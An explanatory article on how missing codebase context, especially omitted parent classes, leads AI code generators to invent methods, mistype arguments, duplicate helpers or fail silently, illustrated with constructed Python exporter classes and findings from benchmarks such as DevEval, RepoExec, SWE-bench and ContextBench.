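# How missing codebase context makes AI code generators fail, and why omitted parent classes matter

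## What does a code generator need to know about a codebase, and how does it find out?

Repository-level code generation means using a language model to write or change code inside an existing software project, also called a repository or codebase. A project can hold thousands of files, and the new code has to work with the existing code. Tao, Qin and Liu (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, distinguish this from more familiar requests, such as one for a standard sorting routine, which a model can answer from general knowledge. Completing a half-written function that relies on a neighbouring file, or fixing a bug that a user has reported, requires knowledge of the particular project. The model gets that knowledge mainly from its context, which is all the text it receives for the task: the instructions, the request, and a selection of the project's code. The model has to guess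 whatever that selection leaves out.

### What new code borrows from old code

Two short files from an invented project, which saves tables of data to disk, contain most of the vocabulary.

```python
# base.py
from files import write_file

class Exporter:
    def __init__(self, folder):
        self.folder = folder

    def save(self, name, rows):
        write_file(self.folder, name, self.render(rows))

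    def render(self, rows):
        raise NotImplementedError

# csv_export.py
from base import Exporter

class CsvExporter(Exporter):
    def render(self, rows):
        return "\n".join(",".join(row) for row in rows)
```

A function is a named piece of code that does one job, and other code runs it by calling it, as in `write_file(...)`. A class bundles data with the functions that work on that data, which are called methods. The lines that begin with `from` are imports, which make something from another file available; `base.py` imports `write_file` from a third file, `files.py`. `Exporter` is a parent class, and `CsvExporter` is its subclass, as shown by the name `Exporter` in brackets after `CsvExporter`. The subclass inherits everything `Exporter` has, including the method `save`, but overrides one method, `render`, replacing the parent's version with its own.

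When a program calls `save` on a `CsvExporter` to save a table, it runs a method that does not appear in `csv_export.py`. Python finds `save` in the parent class, `save` calls the subclass's `render` to turn the table into text, and `write_file` writes the text to disk.

Someone who has read `base.py` can fulfil the request "add an exporter for JSON" (another text format for data) in a few lines, by writing a subclass of `Exporter` with its own `render`. The request does not include the names `render` and `save`, or the rule that `render` must return text and leave the writing to `save`. `Exporter` is a dependency of the new code, meaning that the new code relies on it. The requirement that each subclass supply a `render` is an inherited constraint, a rule that a parent class sets for its subclasses.

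Real projects work the same way. *RepoExec* (Le Hai, Nguyen and Bui, 2024) gives the example of a function that turns a name written `LikeThis` into one written `like_this`. Its description covers the output for ordinary text but not what to do when the input isn't text. In that case, the function must raise the project's own error, `InvalidInputError`, which is defined in another file and is a subclass of one of Python's built-in errors. Any competent model could write a working conversion without knowing this, but it could not handle non-text input the way the project requires.

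*DevEval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than a million functions from 500 Python projects and found that 73 percent rely on other code in the same project, with about three dependencies each. About 30 percent of those dependencies are in a different file. In the same study, GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, wrote functions from only a name and a description, and 17 percent passed the tests. With the rest of the file in the context, 53 percent passed. Allowing ten attempts without the file raised the pass rate only to 23 percent. A newer model would presumably do better in all three conditions, but retrying would still not give it names missing from its context.

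A model may have learned some of the missing context in training. Tao and colleagues point out that strong models may have memorised common public libraries, so a task in a famous open-source project is easier than the same task in a company's private code. But training is a poor substitute for reading the code. Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, note that a model trained on a project is out of date as soon as the project changes, and that models recall specific facts from training less reliably than they read them from the context.

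### Why the model cannot simply read everything

A language model reads text as tokens, pieces of a few characters each, and its context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle at once. Anthropic's *Models overview* puts the window of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of late 2026, at one million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 for that model. The 500 projects of Li and colleagues averaged 1.1 million tokens, so the average project would be slightly too big for either window, though plenty of smaller ones would fit whole. Large projects are far too big. The test in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws on twelve projects that average 438,000 lines, which is more than four million tokens at a rough ten tokens a line. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) describes customers whose codebases run to many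 millions of lines.

Filling Claude Fable 5.2's window also costs $8 per request at list price, before any output. OpenAI doubles its input price once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, so a full window on GPT-6 Astra costs about $21. If a codebase fits in the window, though, keeping it there for later requests is fairly cheap, because providers discount text they have already processed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $0.20 per million tokens for rereading.

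The better reason for selecting context is accuracy. When Jimenez and colleagues increased the retrieved files given to Claude 2 from 13,000 tokens to 50,000, the share of files needing edits that were in the context rose from 30 to 51 percent, but the share of problems solved fell from 1.96 to 1.22 percent. The numbers are small, since on 2,294 problems that is a drop from about 45 solutions to 28. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a test with a steeper fall, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 29 percent of problems with 32,000 tokens of context and 3 percent with 256,000.

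Practitioners call the effect context rot, and it varies between models. When *RepoReasoner* (2026) tripled the retrieved text from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens on a task of predicting code output, the small model Qwen-2.5-14B improved from 36.0 to 40.3 percent, while its code-specialised version dropped from 40.4 to 37.8 percent. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a gradual loss of precision that occurs in all models but is milder in some. All the models in these tests are older than those with million-token windows, and I would not assume the decline is the same size in the newer ones.

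### Searching before the writing starts

If the model can have only part of the codebase, something has to choose the part. The older method is a fixed pipeline, which Le-Anh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language*, write as a formula. In slightly simplified notation it is

output = G(P + R(P, K))

P is the prompt, such as the name and description of the function to write, and K is the codebase. The retriever R takes both and returns pieces of code. The plus sign joins those pieces to the prompt, and the generator G, a language model, turns the joined text into new code.

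Before any request arrives, a program splits the files into chunks, often of about twenty lines, and stores them in an index. For each request, it ranks the chunks by similarity and adds the top few to the prompt. The ranking usually uses either BM25 or embedding search. BM25, a standard word-matching formula, adds up a score for every word that the request and a chunk share. Rare words count for more, each repeat of a word adds less than the last, and long chunks are penalized so that they don't rank higher just because of their length. Embedding search uses a neural network to turn the request and each chunk into lists of numbers, q and d, and ranks the chunks by the cosine of the angle between them, (q · d) / (|q| |d|), which is close to 1 when the two point the same way. Both methods can miss code that a task needs, because that code may look nothing like the request.

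In the formula, R uses only P and K, and it finishes before G begins. But the names of a function's dependencies are in its body, which has not been written yet, so the retriever has to predict them. G receives nothing from K except what R passes on, so if R leaves out `base.py`, a retrieval miss, no later step can fetch it. Some systems relax these limits a little. RepoCoder, an earlier system that Le-Anh and colleagues describe, uses its first draft as the query for another search.

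### Searching along the way

A coding agent has no such fixed order. Anthropic's working definition of an agent is a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". A coding agent's tools are mostly ordinary ones for listing folders, searching for words, opening and editing files, and running tests. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code might repair failing tests by running them, reading the error message, searching for the relevant files, reading and editing those files, and running the tests again.

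In the notation above, the single R(P, K) gives way to a repeated step:

Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ + T(G(Pₜ), K)

Here T is whichever tool the model's latest output calls for, and its result joins the context for the next round. For the JSON request, an agent might open `csv_export.py` as an example to copy, see `Exporter` in the import line, search for that exact word, and open `base.py`. An exact search follows a name from one file to the next, which a similarity ranking does not do. The weak point is now the model's choices. It must decide to look for the parent class and not stop too early, and agents sometimes fail to do so.

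Products mix the two methods. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues associate the prepared index with assistants inside code editors, such as Cursor, and live exploration with command-line agents, such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, but an agent can also have an index search among its tools. Claude Code loads one file of project notes at the start and finds the rest as it goes. Anthropic went further in this direction, according to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), by cutting more than 80 percent of the agent's standing instructions for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Many agents also hand exploration to a sub-agent, a second model run with its own context window, which sends back only a summary. This keeps the main context uncluttered, but the summary may omit an important line.

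### Keeping score

Researchers grade a retriever against the gold context, the code that people have judged necessary for a task. For *ContextBench* (2026), a set of 1,136 bug fixes and similar tasks, developers started from the change that had solved each problem and traced the functions it calls, the classes it uses and their parent classes. They then gave GPT-5 only this code and had it attempt the task, typically five times. If one attempt passed the tests, the context counted as sufficient, and another developer removed the code that wasn't needed. If the attempts kept failing, three annotators resolved the case together. Gold context is therefore a judgement based on one solution, and a different correct solution might need somewhat different code.

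Suppose a task has a gold context of five pieces of code, and the retriever returns eight pieces, four of them from the gold context. Recall is the share of the gold context that the retriever found, 4 out of 5, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of the retrieved code that belongs to the gold context, 4 out of 8, or 50 percent. If the model then writes code once for each of ten such tasks and six of the results pass the tests, Pass@1 is 60 percent.

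Recall is 80 percent whether the missing fifth piece is a trivial constant or the parent class that everything else depends on. The scores also change with the unit of counting. GPT-5, running in a simple agent named mini-SWE-agent on a 500-task subset of ContextBench, had a precision of 71 percent by files and 30 percent by lines, presumably because it opened the right files but read many lines that the fix did not need. Li and colleagues also use the word "recall" for something else, the share of the expected dependencies that appear in the finished code. A model can do badly on that measure even when it has been given every definition.

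Pass@1 depends on the tests, and tests cover only part of what a project expects. The evaluation group METR had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes) that the automatic grader had scored as correct. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would not merge many of them.

Three benchmarks recur in this literature. DevEval gives the model a function's name, a description and the whole project. The model must write the function's body, which the project's own tests then check. RepoExec has 355 functions for the model to write and supplies their dependencies in the prompt, so it tests whether the model uses those dependencies without having to search for them. SWE-bench contains 2,294 real problem reports from the code-sharing site GitHub. For each one, the model must edit the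 codebase so that the tests for that problem pass and the older tests still pass.

When Jimenez and colleagues first tested models on SWE-bench in 2023, they used a retrieval pipeline, and Claude 2 solved under 2 percent of the problems. *SWE-bench Verified* is a 500-problem subset that developers checked by hand, though the research group Epoch AI now labels it flawed. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark describes today's procedure, in which the model works in a loop with tools for running commands and editing files. The strongest systems of late 2026 all work this way, and Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 running engineering work for days while coordinating hundreds of sub-agents.

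Much of the research on retrieval still uses fixed pipelines and small models. In a February 2026 paper, Le-Anh and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini and two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Fixed pipelines let researchers control exactly which code reaches the model, so such experiments are good evidence of what happens when a definition is absent, but much weaker evidence of how often a current agent ends up without one.

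## What does the generated code get wrong when a definition is missing?

When a definition is missing, a language model usually guesses instead of requesting it, which leads to four kinds of mistakes. The code may call a function or method that does not exist, pass or return the wrong type of data, duplicate something the project already has, or run without errors while breaking one of the project's rules.

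### Invented members

The members of an object are its data and its methods. Le-Anh and colleagues describe a case in which Qwen2.5-Coder had to write a function named `_list_existing`. The function relies on the project's own `FileSystem` object, which has methods for dealing with files and folders. The retrieved chunks contained two of those methods but not the one the function needed. In simplified form:

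```python
# methods in the retrieved code
filesystem.isdir(path)      # is this path a folder?
filesystem.listdir(path)    # what does this folder contain?

# method the retriever left out
filesystem.exists(path)     # is there anything at this path?

# what the model wrote
filesystem.isfile(path)     # no such method
```

When the program reached the line the model wrote, it stopped with an `AttributeError`, which Python raises when code tries to use an attribute or method that an object doesn't have.

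`isfile` was a reasonable guess. Python's standard library has functions named `isdir`, `listdir`, `exists` and `isfile`, and `isdir` and `isfile` are in the same module. The project's object had plainly borrowed the names `isdir` and `listdir`, so anyone who saw only those would expect it to have `isfile` too, and nothing in the context contradicted this.

The crash may even have been the better outcome. If the project had defined `isfile`, a function meant to list every existing path would have run but left out folders, because `isfile` is false for them.

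Models also invent names when they use public libraries. *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `pd.read_exel`, a misspelling of a function in pandas, a popular library for working with tables. A call to a function that doesn't exist is still grammatical Python, so it fails only when the line runs, and techniques that force a model to write grammatical code don't prevent it. But the model had presumably seen `read_excel` many times in training and made a slip, whereas it had no such way of knowing what the `FileSystem` object contains.

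Invented names are also the easiest of these mistakes to catch automatically, because a program can compare each name with a list of the names that exist. Khati and colleagues built such a checker for five public code libraries. On 200 short programs, it caught 141 of the 161 faulty ones and raised no false alarms, though the researchers had collected the faulty programs to show exactly the errors it looks for.

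### Wrong arguments and return types

A function's callees are the functions it calls, and their definitions show which arguments they take. A model given only the name `write_file` might call it with a path and some text. The real function takes a folder, a name and some text, so the call would be missing an argument and Python would raise a `TypeError`.

A function's callers show what its result has to look like. In the exporter project, you can tell that `render` must return text from its caller, `save`, but not from the code that `render` itself calls.

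*In Line with Context* (Hu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) motivates its retrieval system with an example in which the prompt left out the code that calls the function to be written. The prompt contained only the unfinished function and some of the project's utility functions. The model chose an existing utility, `extract_functions`, but it was the wrong one, and the result was a `dict` (a set of labelled values) where the project needed a `list[str]` (a list of strings). When the researchers placed the unfinished function inside the code that calls it, the model used the right utilities and returned a list of strings. This is one example, chosen to promote a method, but the mechanism is easy to follow, because a list of available functions doesn't show which one the project needs or what form the result should take.

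These mistakes can surface far from their source. Python doesn't check return types by itself, and looping over a `dict` yields its keys, so a caller that loops over the result would continue with the wrong strings. A caller that reads the first item would probably crash, and the error message would point to the caller even though the caller is correct.

Benchmarks such as DevEval and RepoExec take their tasks from finished projects, so the code that calls the target function is usually still in place. But a function written for a new feature may have no callers yet, in which case the request has to specify the return type.

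### Rewrites of code that already exists

Suppose a model has to save a report in the exporter project and sees neither `write_file` nor any code that uses it. It will write its own few lines to open a file and write the text, and they will probably work. But the project now has two ways of writing files. If `write_file` also creates missing folders, the new code won't, and later fixing a bug in `write_file` won't fix it in the new code.

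Le-Anh and colleagues say that missing dependencies lead to redundant rewriting as well as outright errors. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that first drafts may reimplement code the project already has. Such rewriting does not itself produce an error message, so the evidence for it is indirect. One measure is the dependency invocation rate, the share of the reference solution's dependencies that the generated code calls. On RepoExec's functions, with BM25 choosing the context, the rate was 40 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder and 50 percent for the 7-billion version. The best retriever in the same test raised these rates only to 45 and 53 percent.

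The count of uncalled dependencies shows how often small models bypass the project's own code, but only some of these cases are duplication. In the others, the model may have skipped the step that needed the helper, called something else, or found a correct solution without it.

### Silent failures

The silent failure is the hardest of the four kinds to detect, because the code runs and may pass its tests. For example, the name-converting function in RepoExec must raise the project's own `InvalidInputError`. A model that hasn't seen this error would naturally raise the built-in Python error it is based on. A test that expects the built-in error would pass, but code elsewhere in the project that catches `InvalidInputError` would not catch the built-in one, and bad input that the project used to handle could now stop the program. Missing constants can cause the same problem, because a model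 that can't see the project's time limit for a network request will make up a plausible number.

Khati and colleagues describe a repair that caused a silent failure. Their tool detects invented names and replaces each one with the closest real name. When a program contained `np.arrya`, the tool changed it to `np.array`, which builds a list-like array of numbers. The task called for `np.mean`, which computes an average, so the repaired program no longer crashed but still did the wrong thing. A coding agent that runs its code and reads the error message can make the same mistake. In the `FileSystem` case, swapping `isfile` for `isdir` would also have removed the `AttributeError`.

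### What goes wrong in real classes

Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, tested models on code from real projects without showing them the rest of the project. They reduced 400 Python classes from open-source projects to skeletons containing only the class and method names, parameters and docstrings (written descriptions). Seven models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, then filled in the code. For comparison, the models also filled in the classes in ClassEval, a set of 100 that researchers wrote by hand for testing and that depend on little outside code.

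The models passed 84 to 89 percent of the tests on the hand-written classes and 25 to 34 percent on the real ones. These are shares of individual tests, so Pass@1 would presumably be lower. Half of the real classes came from projects created after March 2025, too late to be in any model's training data. Six of the seven models did about equally well on the old and new classes, and the difference for the seventh was negligible.

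`AttributeError`, `TypeError` and `AssertionError` made up 84 percent of the failures. On the hand-written classes, most failures were `AssertionError`, which means the code ran but its result didn't match the one the test expected. On the real classes, `AttributeError` and `TypeError` dominated. One would expect this if models were guessing at members and types they can't see, although both errors also have other causes.

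The study can't show that missing context explains the whole gap of more than 50 points. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they tested every real class without its project, so there is no version with the context restored to compare against. The gap was also nearly as large for classes with few links to other code as for classes with many. A program called Pynguin generated the tests for both sets, but those for the real classes more often checked complicated types or needed outside packages. In a sample of 78 of the real classes, nine had tests that contained no explicit check and only expected the code to raise an exception. Code that crashed for the wrong reason could presumably pass such a test.

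Newer models also fail often when no project code is missing. *ClassEval-Pro* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 300 classes that need nothing beyond Python's standard library. The best model had a Pass@1 of 45.6 percent. The researchers sorted 500 failures by hand and classed 56.2 percent as logic errors and 38.0 percent as dependency errors. These dependencies are between methods of the same class that call each other or share data, so a large number of dependency errors does not by itself show that retrieval missed something.

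One experiment withheld context on purpose. The models wrote each method separately, seeing the class outline but not the code of the other methods, and a program then combined the methods. Pass@1 fell as low as 1.3 percent, compared with 28 to 46 percent when the models wrote the whole class at once.

Rahman and colleagues also tried retrieval, adding to each prompt the full code of the two older classes whose skeletons most resembled the new one. These classes came from other projects, so they could show how such a class is usually written but could not supply the missing definitions. When the docstrings were incomplete, the share of tests passed rose by 4 to 7 points, a statistically significant gain for five of the seven models. The average gain was 1.6 points with complete docstrings and 3.6 points with none, and no model's gain was significant in either case.

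Across all three conditions, retrieval improved 347 results and made 183 worse. The retrieved examples reduced logic errors but sometimes introduced dependency errors, presumably because a model copied an import or call that made sense only in the example's own project.

### Do tests catch these errors?

Wang, Lan and colleagues, citing prior work in *Code Refinement with Repository Context*, write that 90.59 percent of "knowledge-conflicting hallucinations" make the code fail every test. These are cases where the code contradicts the facts about a library or about the names it uses. The paper studies code that models revise after a reviewer's comments, and it uses the figure to show how much harm a model does when it guesses at a variable, function or class defined elsewhere in the project.

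That work is most likely *Exploring and Evaluating Hallucinations in LLM-Powered Code Generation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which Khati and colleagues credit with the category. Liu and colleagues sorted 2,119 errors into five types, with knowledge conflicts making up 15.1 percent, and charted how much of the code with each type passed all, some or none of its tests. They don't mention 90.59 percent when discussing the chart, so the match isn't certain. But they report that, for every type, at most 10 percent of the code passed all its tests, which is compatible with that figure.

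If this is the source, the number has little to do with missing project code, because the tasks were short programming exercises and data-science problems that used public libraries and had no surrounding project. One program counted as a knowledge conflict defines `max_len_str` and then refers to `max_len_len_str`, a slip in the model's own code. The models were CodeRL and CodeGen, with about 770 million and 1 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5. The data-science problems had an average of 1.6 tests each, so failing every test often meant failing just one. The chart counts programs that contain an error and fail, which doesn't show that the error caused the failure, especially since some programs contained several errors.

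*Beyond Functional Correctness*, an expanded version of the study, adds functions from real Python and Java projects, which five models had to write without any of the surrounding code. Across these and the short exercises, programs with no hallucination passed their tests 54.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for programs that used an undefined variable and 4.8 percent for those that got a library or project fact wrong. So tests catch nearly all of these errors, at least when they run the faulty line. The few programs that passed anyway may contain silent failures, or the faulty line may never have run.

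DeepSeek-R1, the largest of the five models, hallucinated least, but mistakes about libraries and projects made up a larger share of its hallucinations than of any other model's. That would make sense if stronger models reason better but still have no access to project code that isn't in their input.

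## Why does leaving out a parent class cause errors?

New code that uses a helper function such as `write_file` has to call it by name. With inheritance, old code can also call new code, because a parent class calls methods that its subclasses supply. Only the parent's code shows when it calls them and with what arguments, so a subclass can break one of the parent's rules without mentioning anything connected with it. The only visible sign that such a rule might exist is the parent's name in parentheses on the subclass's first line.

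The class below is a constructed example, similar to the earlier `Exporter` but with stricter rules. No model wrote the class or the attempts that follow.

```python
# record_exporter.py
from abc import ABC, abstractmethod

class RecordExporter(ABC):
    def __init__(self, store):
        self._store = store

    @abstractmethod
    def _rows(self):
        """Return the records to export."""

    def export(self, name):
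        public = []
        for row in self._rows():
            public.append({key: value for key, value in row.items()
                           if not key.startswith("_")})
        self._write(name, public)

    def _write(self, name, rows):
        self._store[name] = str(rows)
```

Each record is a `dict`, such as `{"name": "Ada", "_card": "4929"}`, and a key that starts with an underscore marks a private field. `export` gets the records from `_rows`, drops their private fields and passes the rest to `_write`. `_write` saves them as plain text in `_store`, a `dict` that maps file names to file contents.

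### What a subclass takes from its ancestors

Fields are the simplest case. Every record exporter has a `_store`, although the line that creates it is only in the parent's file.

That line is in the constructor, `__init__`, which runs when the program makes a new object. Python runs the parent's constructor automatically only if the subclass doesn't define its own. A subclass that does must call the parent's, usually by writing `super().__init__(...)`. According to the documentation of CodeQL, a tool that searches code for mistakes, an object will probably "end up in an incorrect state" if this call is missing. A class with several parents can have the same problem even if its own code is correct, because one of the parents may leave out its own `super()` call.

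`@abstractmethod` makes `_rows` a required method. According to Python's *abc* documentation, a program can't create an object of a class until the class overrides every such method. The earlier `Exporter` had a weaker form of this rule. Its `render` raised an error only when called, so a subclass without a `render` would seem fine until someone tried to save a table.

A subclass also has to match the parent's signatures, meaning the names of its methods and the arguments they take. `export` calls `_write` with a file name and a list of records, so a new `_write` that accepted only the records would cause a `TypeError`. Return values must match too. `export` treats each record as a `dict`, so a `_rows` that returned records as plain lists would cause an `AttributeError` inside `export`.

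`export` is also a template method, meaning it fixes the order of steps and leaves subclasses to fill in some of them. It calls `_rows`, strips the private fields, and then calls `_write`. A subclass that opened a database connection in `_write` and used it in `_rows` would fail on the first export.

Some rules are known only to the people who work on the project. For example, other parts of the program might share the records that `_rows` returns, so exporters must not change them. The parent's code doesn't show this, so a model that had read all of it could still break the rule.

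### Three errors from one missing file

Suppose the request is to add `CustomerExporter`, a subclass of `RecordExporter` that saves customers as JSON. Other code will run it with `CustomerExporter(store, customers).export("customers.json")`, where `store` is a `dict` of file names and contents. Leaving out the import lines, a correct answer is short:

```python
class CustomerExporter(RecordExporter):
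    def __init__(self, store, customers):
        super().__init__(store)
        self._customers = customers

    def _rows(self):
        return self._customers

    def _write(self, name, rows):
        self._store[name] = json.dumps(rows)
```

A model that sees only the request knows the names of the two classes, the constructor's arguments and the method `export`. It has to guess how the parent gets its records and turns them into text. A sensible guess might be:

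```python
class CustomerExporter(RecordExporter):
    def __init__(self, store, customers):
        self.store = store
        self.customers = customers

    def get_rows(self):
        return self.customers

    def to_text(self, rows):
        return json.dumps(rows)
```

Python raises a `TypeError` as soon as the program tries to create a `CustomerExporter`, and the message includes the name of the missing method, `_rows`. A model that receives this message can fix the error by renaming `get_rows` to `_rows`.

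The program next fails when it calls `export`. The parent's `export` collects the records, strips them and calls the parent's `_write`, which raises an `AttributeError` because the object has a `store` but no `_store`. The new constructor never called the parent's constructor, which would have created `_store`.

Adding `super().__init__(store)` is the right repair. Writing `self._store = store` by hand also removes the error, but the subclass can break if someone later adds another line to the parent's constructor. In *def __init__(self):*, a Python mailing list thread, one programmer gives this as a reason to treat the call as mandatory. If subclasses could skip the call, the parent's author would have to promise never to need it and could not freely change the class later.

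Either repair leads to a further problem. The export now runs, but the file contains the parent's plain text instead of JSON, because nothing in the parent calls `to_text`. A model that still hasn't seen the parent doesn't know about `_write`. It does know about `export`, which is in the request, so the obvious move is to override that:

```python
    def export(self, name):
        self.store[name] = self.to_text(self._rows())
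```

The program now runs without an error and writes valid JSON. For a customer in Leeds with a stored card number, the correct class and this one produce different files:

```text
overrides _write:   [{"name": "Ada", "city": "Leeds"}]
overrides export:   [{"name": "Ada", "city": "Leeds", "_card": "4929"}]
```

The private field leaks because the new `export` replaced the only code that removed it. Both classes would pass a test that uses a customer with no private fields.

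A real model might not follow these steps in this order. If it overrode `export` straight away, it would only need to add `_rows` to get past the `TypeError`, and the `AttributeError` would never appear. But the error messages have the same effect on either route. They contain the names `_rows` and `_store`, which are enough to get the program running, but no information about private fields.

Some languages catch more of these errors in advance. Java's compiler, which checks code before it runs, would reject both a class without `_rows` and a constructor that didn't call the parent's. It would accept the new `export` unless the parent's author had marked the original `final`, which prevents subclasses from overriding it.

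### One level higher

Suppose a programmer later decides that every exporter in the project should strip private fields, and moves `export` into a new class above `RecordExporter`:

```python
# base_exporter.py
class BaseExporter(ABC):
    def export(self, name):
        ...  # as before: strips private fields, then calls _write

# record_exporter.py
class RecordExporter(BaseExporter):
    ...      # __init__, _rows and _write, as before
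```

The program behaves exactly as it did. But consider a model that receives the request and all of `record_exporter.py`, and nothing else. It can see the constructor, the required `_rows` and the signature of `_write`. It can't see an `export`, and the request mentions one, so it writes its own:

```python
class CustomerExporter(RecordExporter):
    def __init__(self, store, customers):
        super().__init__(store)
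        self._customers = customers

    def _rows(self):
        return self._customers

    def _write(self, name, rows):
        self._store[name] = json.dumps(rows)

    def export(self, name):
        self._write(name, self._rows())
```

The code no longer raises the `TypeError` or the `AttributeError`, but the leak is still there. The code also looks better than the earlier attempt because it follows every rule in the file the model could read. If the gold context is the two classes, retrieving one gives 50 percent recall, and the missing class contains the rule that Python doesn't enforce.

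The other rules would still work if they moved up to `BaseExporter`. Creating an object without `_rows` would still raise an error, because Python enforces required methods from every ancestor. `super().__init__(store)` would still find the constructor, because Python searches the ancestors in turn until it finds one. So moving a rule further up does the most harm when breaking the rule causes no error.

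A system that limits how far it searches can miss such a rule. *CatCoder* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a retrieval system for Java and Rust that adds the fields and method signatures of related types to the prompt. It includes only types one step away from the function's own class and the types in its signature, because a full map would be too long and relevance tends to fall with distance. This limit suits types that a function merely uses, but a subclass must follow its grandparent's rules as well as its parent's, and a grandparent is at least two steps away. Signatures alone would also show a model that `export` exists but not that it strips anything.

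### The same errors in real code

The two errors that stop the program in the constructed example were also the most common when Rahman and colleagues tested models on real classes. On the newer half of those classes, `AttributeError` made up 46 percent of the failures and `TypeError` 24 percent. The researchers think models have particular trouble with attributes in inheritance hierarchies, though their numbers don't show how many of the errors involved an inherited member.

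A parent class's code must also work for its subclasses, and an agent can miss this. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a patch that the coding agent Bloop wrote for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy's `Permutation` class built many of its objects through a helper method, `_af_new`, that always made a plain `Permutation`. Creating an object of a subclass, or doing arithmetic with one, could therefore return a plain `Permutation` without whatever the subclass had added.

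The correct fix changed `_af_new` and several other methods, such as `unrank_lex`, so that they build an object of whichever class the program is using. Bloop changed part of the method that starts object creation and left the helper methods alone. Its patch passed SWE-bench's original tests but failed a stricter set that the researchers had built. This is a real case of broken inheritance that the original tests didn't detect, though the cause was not necessarily a failure to retrieve the right code, since an agent working on SWE-bench can open any file in the project.

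Tools that look at one class at a time have a related problem. *LLM Test Generation via Iterative Hybrid Program Analysis* (2025) presents Panta, which has a language model write tests, guided by an analysis of the possible paths through the code. Its developers report that Panta works less well on classes that rely on inheritance, because some of the methods it would need to analyse are defined outside the class it is looking at. They plan to add context from other classes.

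### Do models follow the chain when they can?

A model with access to every ancestor still has to read all of them. In June 2025, Mazur, Radermacher and colleagues tested this in *Querying Large Automotive Software Models* with a formal description of 384 classes used to analyse the timing of vehicle software. The file lists each class with its fields and parents, and has 13,572 lines, or about 118,000 tokens.

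The researchers wrote 20 questions about the file, five of each of four types. The first type asked for the fields of one class, without the inherited ones. The second asked for all the fields of a class, including those inherited through a single line of ancestors, and the third did the same for classes with several lines of ancestors. The fourth required some understanding of what the classes were for.

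Four small models answered the questions in two set-ups. In direct prompting, the model received the whole file with the question. In the agent set-up, it received only the file's location and tools to search, jump to a line and scroll. It saw 50 lines at a time and could take up to 100 steps per question. The table shows the share of the 20 questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Release | Whole file in the prompt | Agent with file tools |
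|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 45% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | 80% | 90% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 90% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | 80% | 40% |

The paper's text gives GPT-4.1 mini 90 percent in both set-ups, but its results table lists 16 correct answers out of 20 for direct prompting, which is 80 percent. That is a difference of two questions. The drops of seven questions for GPT-4o mini and eight for Gemini are harder to explain by chance.

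Fifteen of the 80 agent runs ended without an answer because the agent used up its 100 steps. Thirteen of these were GPT-4o mini's. In twelve of them, it opened the file and kept scrolling down, although searching for the class name would have taken it to the right place. At 50 lines a step, it could have covered at most about a third of the file. The other two runs were o4-mini's. The researchers counted unfinished runs as wrong, and o4-mini got only two questions wrong as an agent, so every answer it finished was correct.

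The main fault in the wrong answers was stopping too early. Many agents followed the inheritance for one or two levels and then answered, so their lists lacked the fields from higher up. Some found a parent class but didn't check whether it had a parent of its own, which is how an agent would miss `BaseExporter`. Others reached the right class but didn't scroll far enough to see all its fields, or attributed a field to the wrong ancestor.

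The four models still gave 21 wrong answers out of 80 when the prompt contained the whole file, which included every ancestor. Mazur and colleagues don't break the faults down by set-up or the scores by type of question, so it isn't clear how many of the 21 came from stopping partway through a chain of ancestors, or whether the inheritance questions were harder than the rest.

The study has other limits. It tested question answering rather than code generation. An agent that overlooks inherited fields when answering questions would presumably also overlook them when writing a subclass, but running the subclass might produce an error that leads it to look for them. All the classes were in one file, whereas an agent in an ordinary project may have to open a new file for each ancestor. The researchers chose small models because carmakers often need to run models on their own machines, and these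 models are now well behind the strongest systems. GPT-4.1 mini, one of the four models tested, also graded the answers, though the researchers checked a random sample by hand.

The paper's main argument for agents is that they use far fewer tokens, with about 640 to 780 input tokens per question compared with 118,000 to 137,000 for direct prompting. The agent figures look too low, because one 50-line view of this file takes more than 400 tokens and finding a class and its ancestors would usually take several views. The agents' input also varied by only about six tokens between questions, the same variation that differences in question wording caused in direct prompting. The count probably covers only the agent's first step, before it had read any of the file.

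*RECUBE* (Hong, Ascoli and Choi, 2026), a newer benchmark, compares the same two set-ups for writing code. It takes 366 files from recent Python projects, removes the imports and function bodies from one file at a time, and has eight models rebuild the missing code from the related files. With all of those files in the prompt, GPT-5, the best of the eight, produced code that passed every test for 37.57 percent of the files. This standard is strict, since each file has about 29 tests on average. The benchmark covers all kinds of dependencies, so it doesn't isolate inheritance. But like the automotive study, it shows that models make many mistakes even with the relevant definitions in their context. Agents that explored the files themselves helped most when the context window was tight, and their advantage shrank, and could reverse, as the window grew.

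### When an omitted parent does little harm

In many projects a parent class has several subclasses, and a sibling can substitute for the parent in a model's context. If the exporter project already had a correct `OrderExporter`, a model could copy its structure, including the `super()` call and the `_rows` and `_write` methods. It would not override `export` because `OrderExporter` doesn't, even without having the code that shows `export` strips private fields.

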